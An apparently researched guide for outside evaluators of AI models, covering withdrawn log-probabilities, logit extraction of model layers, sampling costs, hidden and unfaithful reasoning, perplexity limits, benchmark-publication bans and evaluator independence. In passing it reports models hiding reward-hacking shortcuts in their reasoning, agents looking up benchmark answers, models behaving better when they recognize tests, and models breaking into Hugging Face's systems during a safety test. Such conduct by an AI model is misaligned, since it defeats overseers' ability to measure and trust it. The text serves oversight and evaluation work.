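| Evaluator's own computer | Open-weight models | Yes | Whole vocabulary |

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities. On the other three models, an evaluator can get them only with reasoning turned off, which few customers would choose for difficult work. For open-weight models, the software library LangChain has the same log-probability setting for two hosts, Together and Fireworks.

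Google introduced log-probabilities on its cloud service in July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told on Google's forum that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

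A service that offers log-probabilities may still limit how many requests can return them. In an older thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reached a daily limit after three requests. An evaluator should therefore send a trial request to every model, including newer ones such as Gemini 4, before designing a study around log-probabilities. The evaluator should also collect all the log-probabilities early in the run.

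### How log-probabilities exposed parts of commercial models

In 2024 two research teams showed that log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal design. A model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Because so many scores come from so few numbers, the scores follow regular patterns. Someone who collects enough scores can work out how many internal numbers there are (the model's width) and then reconstruct much of the layer.

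In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire last layer of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models for under $20, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

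Width is a useful clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. But the last layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its models' layers, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make extraction harder or more expensive.

Extraction of this kind explains the restrictions of 2024 better than the later withdrawals. The method needed both log-probabilities and a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, so a provider could restrict the combination and keep the log-probabilities. Google launched its feature more than a year after the research came out, and the forum reply gave no reason for removing it. One plausible reason is distillation, because a rival that trains on a model's answers learns more from each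 one if it also sees the probabilities of the alternatives.

Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit in the leak. Because the patterns differ from model to model, outsiders could use them to check which model a provider was serving. Removing log-probabilities protects the company from copying, but it also prevents outsiders from making this check.

### What repeated sampling costs

Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can estimate how likely a behavior is by asking the same question many times and counting. To estimate a probability *p* with a standard error of *r* times its value, the number of samples needed is:

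*n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)*

For a probability of 1% and a standard error one-tenth as large, *n* is 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900. The 95% range would still run from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and half as much for batches. If each question has 200 tokens and each reply 300, including reasoning, one sample costs 1.7 cents:

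| True probability | Samples needed | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | $1.70 | $0.85 |
| 10% | 900 | $15 | $8 |
| 1% | 9,900 | $168 | $84 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | $1,698 | $849 |

These prices are for one question. A safety test with 100 questions and a 1% target would cost about $8,400 even in batches, which is most of the university group's $10,000. If the model reasoned for 5,000 more tokens before each reply, one question would cost about $2,640 at the standard price.

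An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on a behavior's rate can spend much less. If the behavior never appears in 300 independent samples, its true rate is probably below 1%, because a behavior with a 1% rate would be absent from all 300 only about 5% of the time. At the prices above, 300 samples cost about $5.

For models that reason, repeated sampling also measures how often customers will get each answer, which log-probabilities can miss. Suppose a model reasons its way to answer A in 70% of attempts and to answer B in the other 30%. Once it has reasoned its way to A, it may give the letter A a probability of 99%, because that probability reflects only one line of reasoning. Losing log-probabilities therefore hurts leak tests and the study of rare behavior more than it hurts ordinary scoring.

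### Asking the model how sure it is

A cheaper substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, which adds only a few tokens to each reply. The evaluator can group the answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of answers in each group that were right. If a model gives 90% as its confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

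In tests of 2023 models, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 was usually better calibrated than their internal probabilities, often with about half the error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models from that year tended to be overconfident when asked how sure they were. These findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be closer to a model's actual accuracy than its internal probabilities are.

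Evaluators can use a model's stated confidence only on questions with known answers, because they have to check it against the results. They would also have to test a model's estimate of how often it would deceive a customer, so they still need to sample its responses to measure rare behavior.

### What providers show of a model's reasoning

Providers that hide a model's reasoning may return nothing, a summary or an encrypted copy. A scaffold can send the encrypted copy back at the next step so the model can continue from it, but the evaluator can't read it. Anthropic began summarizing reasoning with Claude 4 in 2025 but billed for the full text, so the billed token count didn't match the text customers received. DeepSeek shows the full reasoning of its open-weight models.

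When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and safety monitoring in deciding to hide the model's reasoning. The competitive concern is the easiest to understand, because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning to solve the same problems.

A developer may also hide a model's reasoning for safety reasons. It wants to read the reasoning for signs of deception, so it avoids training the model to write only acceptable reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its plans. The reasoning may then contain offensive or dangerous text that the developer doesn't want to show to customers. This is a fair reason to hide reasoning from the general public, but a weak one for hiding it from a vetted evaluator who is looking for the same signs of deception.

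Hidden reasoning makes failures harder to diagnose. When an agent books the wrong flight, the evaluator can see each search and click but may not learn whether the agent misread the date, forgot an instruction or gave up. Successes are also harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up benchmark answers because the agents used a website to do it. A model that remembered an answer from training would leave no such trace outside its reasoning.

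### Auditing a bill for hidden tokens

Customers also can't count the reasoning tokens they pay for. Suppose the university group runs its 1,200 attempts on a model priced like GPT-6 Astra. At 20 calls per attempt and 1,000 output tokens per call, the output costs $1,200. If 80% of that output is hidden reasoning, the group pays $960 for text it never sees. If the provider overstated the hidden tokens by 10%, the bill would rise by $96, and the group couldn't directly detect the error.

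*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for this problem. The provider creates a cryptographic record that can't be changed later and contains a fingerprint of every hidden token. An auditor checks randomly chosen parts of the record to confirm the token count, and compares the meaning of those parts with the final answer to catch meaningless filler. In tests with simulated overcharging, the method detected up to 94.7% of cases.

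It works only if the provider cooperates and both sides trust the auditor. It also can't detect when genuine reasoning was longer than necessary.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs* (2025) trains a model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question and the visible answer, without the provider's cooperation. A high count on a single answer proves little, because the audited model can reason briefly on one attempt and at length on the next. The predictions are more useful for finding a consistent excess over many answers. Neither study found a real provider inflating its counts.

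Evaluators can roughly check the number of reasoning tokens they are billed for by timing each reply. A model that normally writes 100 tokens per second would produce about 2,000 tokens in 20 seconds, so a bill for 10,000 reasoning tokens would need an explanation. Timing is less informative when requests are batched or servers are busy, but recording the reported reasoning tokens and the time for every call costs nothing.

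### How much visible reasoning would reveal

Even full access to a model's reasoning wouldn't establish why it acted as it did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

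Researchers trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned a high score without solving the problem. The models used the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A mention of a hint in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If 5% of a model's reasoning texts mentioned a hint and the model mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used, hints would have affected about 20% of its answers. The share of used hints that a model mentions varies between models and situations, so an evaluator can't assume it is 25%.

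The same problem affects attempts to tell whether a model knew it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) asked models to separate test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human readers scored 0.92. These scores show that models can tell the difference when asked, but they don't measure how often models notice without being asked.

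Visible reasoning can reveal some cases in which a model recognizes a test, because models sometimes write that a task looks like one, but a summary of the reasoning may leave that out. OpenAI now gives a few chosen assessors access to training records and internal models, while ordinary customers have to rely on behavior. The best substitute is a paired test, in which the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or suspiciously tidy files. If the model behaves differently between the two versions, those signs matter, even if its reasoning never mentions them.

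### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

As AI companies removed log-probabilities from their products, they began to publish averages of them as evidence of progress. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed comparing developers by perplexity and released OpenAI's internal figures. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers could agree not to go below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

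According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Base models have finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The fall means that the typical probability these models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 48%. More than half of the fall came in 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

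On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for success.

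The evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

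A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's examples therefore count against using perplexity alone. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress perplexity misses. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a perplexity limit could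 slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov cautions that the same may not hold, especially if companies under a limit put all their effort into other methods.

### What an outsider could verify

Two companies' figures are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total log-probability of −90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. The models predict the passage equally well, but only the second figure falls in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would favor OpenAI.

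Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. But OpenAI and Anthropic also measured their models on different data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test data is small, and that its curve may not account for a change after GPT-4 in how its models split text into tokens.

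A small test set could hide important differences between models. If the log-probability of individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.015, half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. Using a million tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.0015. Comparing the models token by token on the same text would also reduce the uncertainty, but outsiders would need the log-probability of each token to do it.

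A company could also deliberately worsen its model's perplexity to stay within a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z but is otherwise extremely capable. If this model gave 1% of the tokens in a test a probability of one in a billion, its log-perplexity would rise from 0.70 to about 0.90, close to GPT-4's level. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

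| Claim | What checking it requires | Can an outsider check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity of a closed base model | The base model's log-probabilities on a known text | No |
| That a company hasn't manipulated the figure | Training code, training data and further training | Only with access inside the company |
| Capability of a model on sale | API access and money | Yes |
| Relation between perplexity and capability in open-weight models | The weights | Yes |

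Customers can't check the first claim even for models that return some log-probabilities, because the API serves the model after reinforcement learning has changed its probabilities. They can't check the capability of the newest models either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that three points on Anthropic's curve are unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026.

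Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. The third party could write new text, keep it secret until the test and receive only one average from each company. An average over a million tokens would reveal almost nothing about a model's last layer, so the risk of extraction is a poor reason for a company to refuse. Someone would still have to check that each company had run the right model and hadn't tampered with it. According to Faisal, Kaplan supports putting outside auditors inside companies to verify such measurements. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed a limit.

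## Publishing results when a license forbids it

An evaluator can finish a run and then find that the license forbids publishing the results. Programmers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after the database researcher David DeWitt, whose tests embarrassed Oracle in the early 1980s. Database vendors have used these clauses for decades, so the database industry's experience is a good guide to what happens when a company can veto published tests of its product.

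### The Wisconsin benchmark

In 1981 DeWitt's group at the University of Wisconsin was finishing DIRECT, an experimental database machine, and wanted to know how fast it was. No standard test existed, so DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote one. They used artificial tables of up to 10,000 rows, which let them control how many rows each query returned. They also ran the test on other systems and identified those systems by name.

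*Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) reported times for dozens of queries. An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find data without reading a whole table.

| System | Find 100 rows in 10,000, no index | Join two tables, no index | Join two tables, with index | Fetch one row, with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 194 seconds | Over 300 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
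| Commercial Ingres | 38 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| University Ingres | 53 seconds | 10.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 3.8 seconds |
| IDM 500 with accelerator | 22 seconds | Over 300 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| DIRECT | 43 seconds | 10.2 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 46 seconds |

Oracle took five times as long as commercial Ingres to read through one table and pick out 100 rows, one of the simplest database tasks. It did even worse at joins, which match rows from two tables. Oracle compared every row in one table with every row in the other, which meant at least 10 million pairs in this test. Commercial Ingres mostly sorted both tables, then merged them. The IDM 500 used the same slow method as Oracle and also took more than five hours.

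The researchers' own machine, DIRECT, also did badly. It had no indexes and took 46 seconds to fetch a single row. The researchers disclosed a weakness in their Oracle setup as well. Oracle didn't run reliably with a megabyte of memory for recently used data, so they cut it to about 50 kilobytes, while commercial Ingres had 800. When they ran Ingres with only 40 kilobytes, its times hardly changed. That check is less convincing for joins, because Ingres and Oracle joined tables differently. But in a simple search the database reads each part of the table only once, so extra memory could hardly have helped Oracle there.

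The conference version of *Benchmarking Database Systems* covers only Ingres and the IDM 500. The Oracle figures appear only in the full report, which includes a note by DeWitt dated 14 December 1983.

### What DeWitt said and what others added

*The Wisconsin Benchmark* (DeWitt, 1993), DeWitt's earliest account, reports that the head of one unnamed company repeatedly contacted the department chair to complain that the tests had treated its product unfairly. The account doesn't mention Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, or any attempt to have DeWitt fired.

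In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt named Ellison and recalled the message to the chair as "You have to fire this guy." The university had no intention of firing him, and Computerworld later reported DeWitt's joke that Ellison hadn't quite understood tenure. In Dyck's article, DeWitt also said that "everybody" except IBM soon changed their licenses to ban publishing numbers.

All three accounts come from DeWitt, who was in a good position to know but was also a party to the dispute. Other parts of the story have weaker support. Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* repeats, and labels as rumor, the claim that Oracle then refused to hire Wisconsin graduates. Many retellings date the tests to 1982, a year before the full report. None of these accounts quotes Oracle's first clause or gives the date Oracle added it.

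### What happened to testing

DeWitt believes the benchmark became popular mainly because it named real products. Each vendor responded with new numbers and claimed superiority, which forced its rivals to publish theirs. Vendors fixed the weaknesses the test had exposed, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. DeWitt concedes that vendors wasted some time on these "benchmark wars" but thinks customers clearly gained.

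Afterwards, the Wisconsin researchers helped develop two benchmarks for databases with many simultaneous users, but tested only one system with each to avoid another fight. Vendors ignored both benchmarks. DeWitt later called this caution a mistake, though the benchmarks may also have failed because neither summarized a system's performance in a single number.

Vendors also set up their own testing body, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), in 1988. Its early tests grew out of a benchmark, written by a group under the computer scientist Jim Gray, that measured how many simple bank transactions a database could handle per second. The TPC requires an independent audit of each result, but a vendor can skip a test it expects to lose. DeWitt complained that Gray's benchmark couldn't show whether a database had a query optimizer, the part that chooses the fastest way to answer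 a question. According to Software Memories, he also thought the benchmark had led the industry to neglect databases for analysis.

Researchers who want to publish despite a DeWitt clause often hide the product's name. In *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, Olsson and Xin call the clauses a primary reason why papers compare systems with names like "DBMS-X" and why many benchmarks are missing altogether. They wrote for Databricks, a database company that was promoting its own change of policy. Luu gives the example of programmers who describe moving from the free database Postgres to "some commercial database" that ran much more slowly, so readers can't tell which database to avoid.

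No one appears to have measured how many tests the clauses prevented. A researcher could try to estimate this by comparing how often papers named particular products before and after their vendors dropped the clause. For now, the evidence consists of anonymous papers, vendors' own statements and anecdotes.

A veto would distort the results that do appear. Suppose the university group compares two equally good models on its 300 tasks, with four attempts each. The typical error in the measured gap is about 1.9 points. If one vendor allows publication only when its own model comes out ahead, the average published lead will be about 1.5 points (1.9 × √(2/π)), although the true lead is zero. More studies wouldn't correct this, because the vendor would filter each one the same way. If both vendors have a veto and neither accepts second place, readers will see no comparison.

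### Bans, consent and reciprocal testing

Vendors restrict benchmarks in several ways. Cube, a data software company, collected examples from dozens of vendors in June 2022, and Luu quotes others.

| What the vendor allows | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| No benchmarking, even in private | Salesforce | "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes" |
| Testing, but no publication | InfluxDB Cloud | "publish or provide any benchmark, comparison or performance test results" |
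| Publication with consent | Oracle | "without Oracle's prior written consent" |
| Publication with the full method | IBM | "publicly discloses the complete methodology used in the benchmark test" |
| Publication with the full method and a right to test in return | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | "we may perform and disclose the results of Benchmarks of your products" |

IBM also requires testers to install the latest updates and follow all its advice on tuning. These conditions are reasonable for a fair test, but they make it easier for IBM to object, because a tester who misses one recommendation has broken the license.

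The last type is a reciprocal clause. Small Datum (2020), a database engineer's blog, compares it to copyleft, the licensing rule under which anyone who distributes a changed version of a free program must let others change that version too. Suppose a database company forbids others to publish tests of its product but publishes its own test of AWS. By using AWS, it has agreed that Amazon may test its product in return and publish the result, even though its own license forbids this. A university with no product to sell gives up very little under such a clause.

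### Databricks, Snowflake and PlanetScale

In 2021, a public argument led Databricks and Snowflake to drop their license clauses against publishing benchmark results. Databricks announced a record on a TPC benchmark and claimed to be 2.7 times as fast as Snowflake, with 12 times better value for money. Snowflake published its own figures for the same test, which showed the two companies offering about the same value for money. Databricks stood by its numbers. An independent test is most useful to customers in a case like this, where both sets of results come from companies with an interest in winning.

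Databricks then removed its ban and adopted a reciprocal clause. According to Cube, Snowflake followed with a similar change to its policy. SingleStore, another database company, announced that it was removing its own ban in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*.

PlanetScale, which sells hosted databases, changed its policy more recently. Cube's 2022 list quotes PlanetScale's earlier ban on monitoring the product "for any benchmarking or competitive purpose". In *Transparency in benchmarking*, Dicken announced a replacement that lets testers publish if they act in good faith, use a fair method and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. PlanetScale may test the testers' products in return. The new clause forbids publishing results for beta features or misrepresenting the setup, results or cost.

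These removals show that vendors can do business without a veto, but PlanetScale's new clause still gives it some room to object, because the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a method is fair. A tester who follows PlanetScale's published guide should be in a strong position. One who departs from it for a good reason, such as that real customers don't tune their databases so carefully, might have to defend that choice.

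### Do bad benchmarks justify a veto?

Vendors defend the clauses by arguing that careless or rigged tests mislead buyers. The complaint has some basis. *Database management system performance comparisons* (2023), a systematic review of published tests, found that researchers rarely apply the guidelines for fair benchmarking, some of which date from the early 1990s. Settings and data type can greatly change a result. The review warns readers not to conclude from such studies that one database outperforms another.

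Curated SQL, a database blog, replies that testers should publish their configuration and let others check it, and that readers should ignore anyone who refuses. In the Wisconsin report, for example, the researchers disclosed how little memory Oracle had, so readers can judge which results this might have affected.

Disclosure works less well when checking is expensive. A database engineer could repeat a small test on a single machine in an afternoon, but repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $40,000, and some of the models it tested may no longer be available. Most buyers will never rerun such a test and will believe the headline result.

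Even so, a consent clause is a poor remedy for bad testing. It lets the vendor block a careful test that makes its product look slow and approve a careless one that makes it look fast. IBM's approach addresses bad testing directly because it depends on the tester's methods rather than the results. A vendor that finds a mistake can also publish a correction, and it usually has more money and a larger audience than the tester.

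### Would a court enforce the clause?

In the best-known American case, New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software, over a notice that told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without permission. A New York trial court ruled against the company in 2003. The notice had listed the ban among "rules and regulations", and the court found this deceptive because customers might think the ban came from the law instead of the company. The court didn't hold that all bans on publishing benchmarks were invalid, and a vendor could avoid the same fault by making clear that the restriction is its own.

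The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 goes further for the people it covers by voiding terms in standard contracts that stop customers from reviewing a company's goods or services. Protected reviews include a "performance assessment", but the customer must be an individual who had no real chance to negotiate. A freelance journalist with a personal API account would have a good argument that a publication ban was void. The university group would have a weaker one, since the university is normally the customer. The Act also lets companies protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a vendor might rely on this exception for an unreleased product.

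Henderson and Lemley's doubts about AI terms only partly apply to a DeWitt clause. A vendor would still struggle to prove a loss, but copyright law is less likely to override the contract, because a promise to keep test results private looks more like an ordinary confidentiality agreement than a private copyright. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* points readers to an essay in which the programmer David Wheeler argues that this form of censorship should be illegal.

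Vendors have rarely needed a court judgment to stop testers from publishing results. Dyck, who tested databases for the magazine eWeek, wrote in 2002 that threats based on license clauses forbidding publication had already stifled discussion and slowed improvements. A small tester will often give in to a lawyer's letter, because even a successful defense could cost far more than the test did.

### Benchmark clauses in AI terms

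Some companies that sell AI models also have benchmark clauses, mostly because they run general cloud businesses. Google Cloud's 2021 terms and the rules for unreleased services have the strictest wording in the table.

| Terms | What they provide on benchmarks |
|---|---|
| AWS, May 2026 | Publication allowed, with full details and a right to test in return |
| AWS previews, May 2026 | Test observations are confidential |
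| Google Cloud, May 2021 | Publication only with consent, full details and a right to test in return |
| Google Cloud AI previews | No disclosure of outputs to third parties, with many exceptions |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | No ban on benchmarking |
| OpenAI, publication policy | Research publications about the API are welcome |

The reciprocal clause in AWS's terms applies to all its services, including the medical transcription service HealthScribe, the search service OpenSearch, and Bedrock, through which Amazon sells its own and other developers' models. The terms for Amazon's Beijing region, published by its local operator Sinnet, contain the same wording. Microsoft's cloud service Azure had adopted a similar clause by 2021, according to Olsson and Xin.

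Amazon requires anyone who publishes a benchmark to include "all information necessary to replicate" it, and to give Amazon that information too. Read literally, this covers the questions that evaluators keep secret, as they do with some questions so that developers can't train models on them. Database testers seldom had this problem, because a database benchmark still works when its queries are public. The duty to inform Amazon may also apply to unpublished tests, because the clause begins with "If you perform or disclose".

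Suppose the university group keeps 60 of its 300 tasks secret to check whether future models have trained on the other 240. If it tests Claude through Bedrock, it may have to publish all 300 and lose that check. It could ask Amazon to accept the 240 public tasks and a description of the rest, or it could use Anthropic's own API, whose terms have no such condition.

Amazon owns all "Test Observations" from previews and lets customers use them only for internal evaluation. Even the existence of a preview service can be confidential. An evaluator can prepare a benchmark during the preview but should wait until the general release to run the scored attempts.

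Google Cloud's terms of May 2021 had a true DeWitt clause. Customers could test its services, which included AI products for translation and video analysis, but to publish the results they needed written consent, and they also had to provide full details of the tests and let Google test their products in return. Testing on behalf of another very large cloud company also required permission. The clause also appeared in later terms. In an undated Google forum thread, *DeWitt Clause*, a customer quotes the same conditions while asking about AlloyDB, a database that Google didn't launch until 2022. Google can revise its terms at any time, so an evaluator who buys Gemini through Google Cloud should read the current ones before publishing.

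Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which cover products that Google hasn't fully released, also forbid customers to disclose generated output to a third party. A group could perhaps still publish a score, but not the answers that readers would need to check it. Google exempts many products on its main AI platform from the rule, including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and paid preview products in general.

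The database precedent mostly shows what could happen in AI, not what happens now. Evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis regularly publish results for named commercial models, and developers advertise their own scores at every release. Google even lists benchmarks among the priorities of its research credit program, which seems inconsistent with a clause that requires consent to publish them. A developer that banned outside scores while promoting its own would invite the suspicion Luu describes among database users, who wonder what a vendor with such a clause is afraid of.

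Any provider could quickly add a DeWitt clause by revising its terms. A company whose models had started to fall behind would have the most to gain from one. Even without a DeWitt clause, providers can discourage unwelcome tests by closing testers' accounts.

### What a tester can do

A tester whose license requires the vendor's consent to publish should ask for it before running the benchmark, when neither side knows the result. The request should describe the method and seek permission to publish whatever the outcome. A vendor that has agreed can't easily withdraw because its model scored badly. If a vendor wants to see the scores before deciding, it is asking for the power to block results it dislikes. Consent is harder to get for comparisons that include more vendors. If each of four vendors independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, there is only a 24% chance that all four will. The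 paper should name any vendor that refused, so that readers don't assume its model was left out because it was weak.

Testers often hide the product's name, but this offers limited protection. Oracle's clause bans disclosing the results of any test, with or without a name, so a paper that leaves out the name may still break the license. The tester is relying on the vendor being unable to prove which product was tested. This is risky with AI models, because published answers can identify the model, and even prices or speeds may do so. The tester could withhold those details too, but then nobody could repeat the test or use it to choose a model.

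Luu suggests, half in jest, an anonymous market in which people who want a benchmark pool their money and whoever runs it collects the payment. The product would be named but the tester would not, so readers could act on the result but could not find out whether a competitor had produced it.

Changing the host can avoid the clause. Several companies often sell the same model under different terms, and an evaluator who runs an open-weight model without a host has to follow only the license on the weights. The evaluator should check that the new host's terms don't include the developer's restrictions. The results also apply only to that host, because the same model can behave differently on another. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Bedrock, the effort setting never reached the model. A similar fault could produce a wrong score after a switch made for legal reasons.

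Some testers will decide to publish and accept the risk. They should first get legal advice and finish any other work that depends on the same account. They should also release enough detail for a stranger to repeat the test, since a vendor will look for mistakes before it considers legal action. Institutional support matters a great deal. DeWitt's university wouldn't fire a researcher for publishing a paper, but a freelance tester or a student on a short contract may have nobody to help them respond to a vendor's complaint.

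## Staying independent when access depends on the developer

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can usually pay for API access and test it without the developer's help. To test it before release, the evaluator needs an invitation, and the developer decides who gets one and on what conditions. An evaluator who hopes to be invited again therefore has a reason not to upset the developer.

### What early access offers and what it costs

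Many customers and journalists form their opinion of a model in its first days on sale. An evaluator with early access can publish results on launch day, alongside the developer's scores, while other testers are just starting their runs.

Early testers can also see things that customers never will. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that, since GPT-4, outside groups have tested early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during development). For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, plan laboratory work or break into computers. The developer can fix any faults that testers find before release.

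Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, thinks even this is too late. Axios quoted him in July 2026 arguing that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. The week before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, which supports his argument.

In return, evaluators keep what they learn confidential until release, work within the time the developer allows and sometimes show the developer the report before publication. In its September 2026 principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when the report reveals a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the report only reveals a low score.

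The testers who told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks also described sharing one rate-limited endpoint, the address their programs send requests to. If five groups split an endpoint equally for five days, with a limit of 1 million input tokens per minute, each can send 1.44 billion tokens. Without caching, the university group's original plan of eight attempts at 300 tasks would take four of the five days, leaving one day to find and fix bugs.

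If longer tasks took 100 calls each, the same allowance would cover only 138 attempts, and a score of 50% on 138 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, even Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

### Why the next invitation matters

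Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' good side. He attributes short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. This is convincing for the testing windows and API limits, which the developer sets. Benchmarks are expensive mainly because agents work on long tasks, although a developer could pay for the computing.

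A company can influence an evaluator's report without making a threat. It releases a new model every few months, decides each time which evaluators to invite to test it, and doesn't have to explain why it left someone out. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report and then hears nothing about the next model can't tell whether the company took offense, ran short of time or found a better team. Other evaluators can't tell either, and some will be more cautious about criticizing the company as a result.

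Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited to test each new model, and a company that drops an evaluator never invites it again. The evaluator can expect nine more assessments on average. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 70%, the expected number falls to seven, which is a large loss for a few blunt sentences. The evaluator may be wrong about the 70%, but believing it is enough to change what it writes.

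An evaluator can protect its access without lying, by choosing a milder test, moving a bad result from the summary to an appendix, or leaving out a worrying finding that needs another week of checking.

Bias can also arise when every evaluator is frank. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators, and after each release it keeps 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones. After five releases, 88% of the remaining evaluators are lenient, so the published reports are more favorable even though no evaluator has changed its views.

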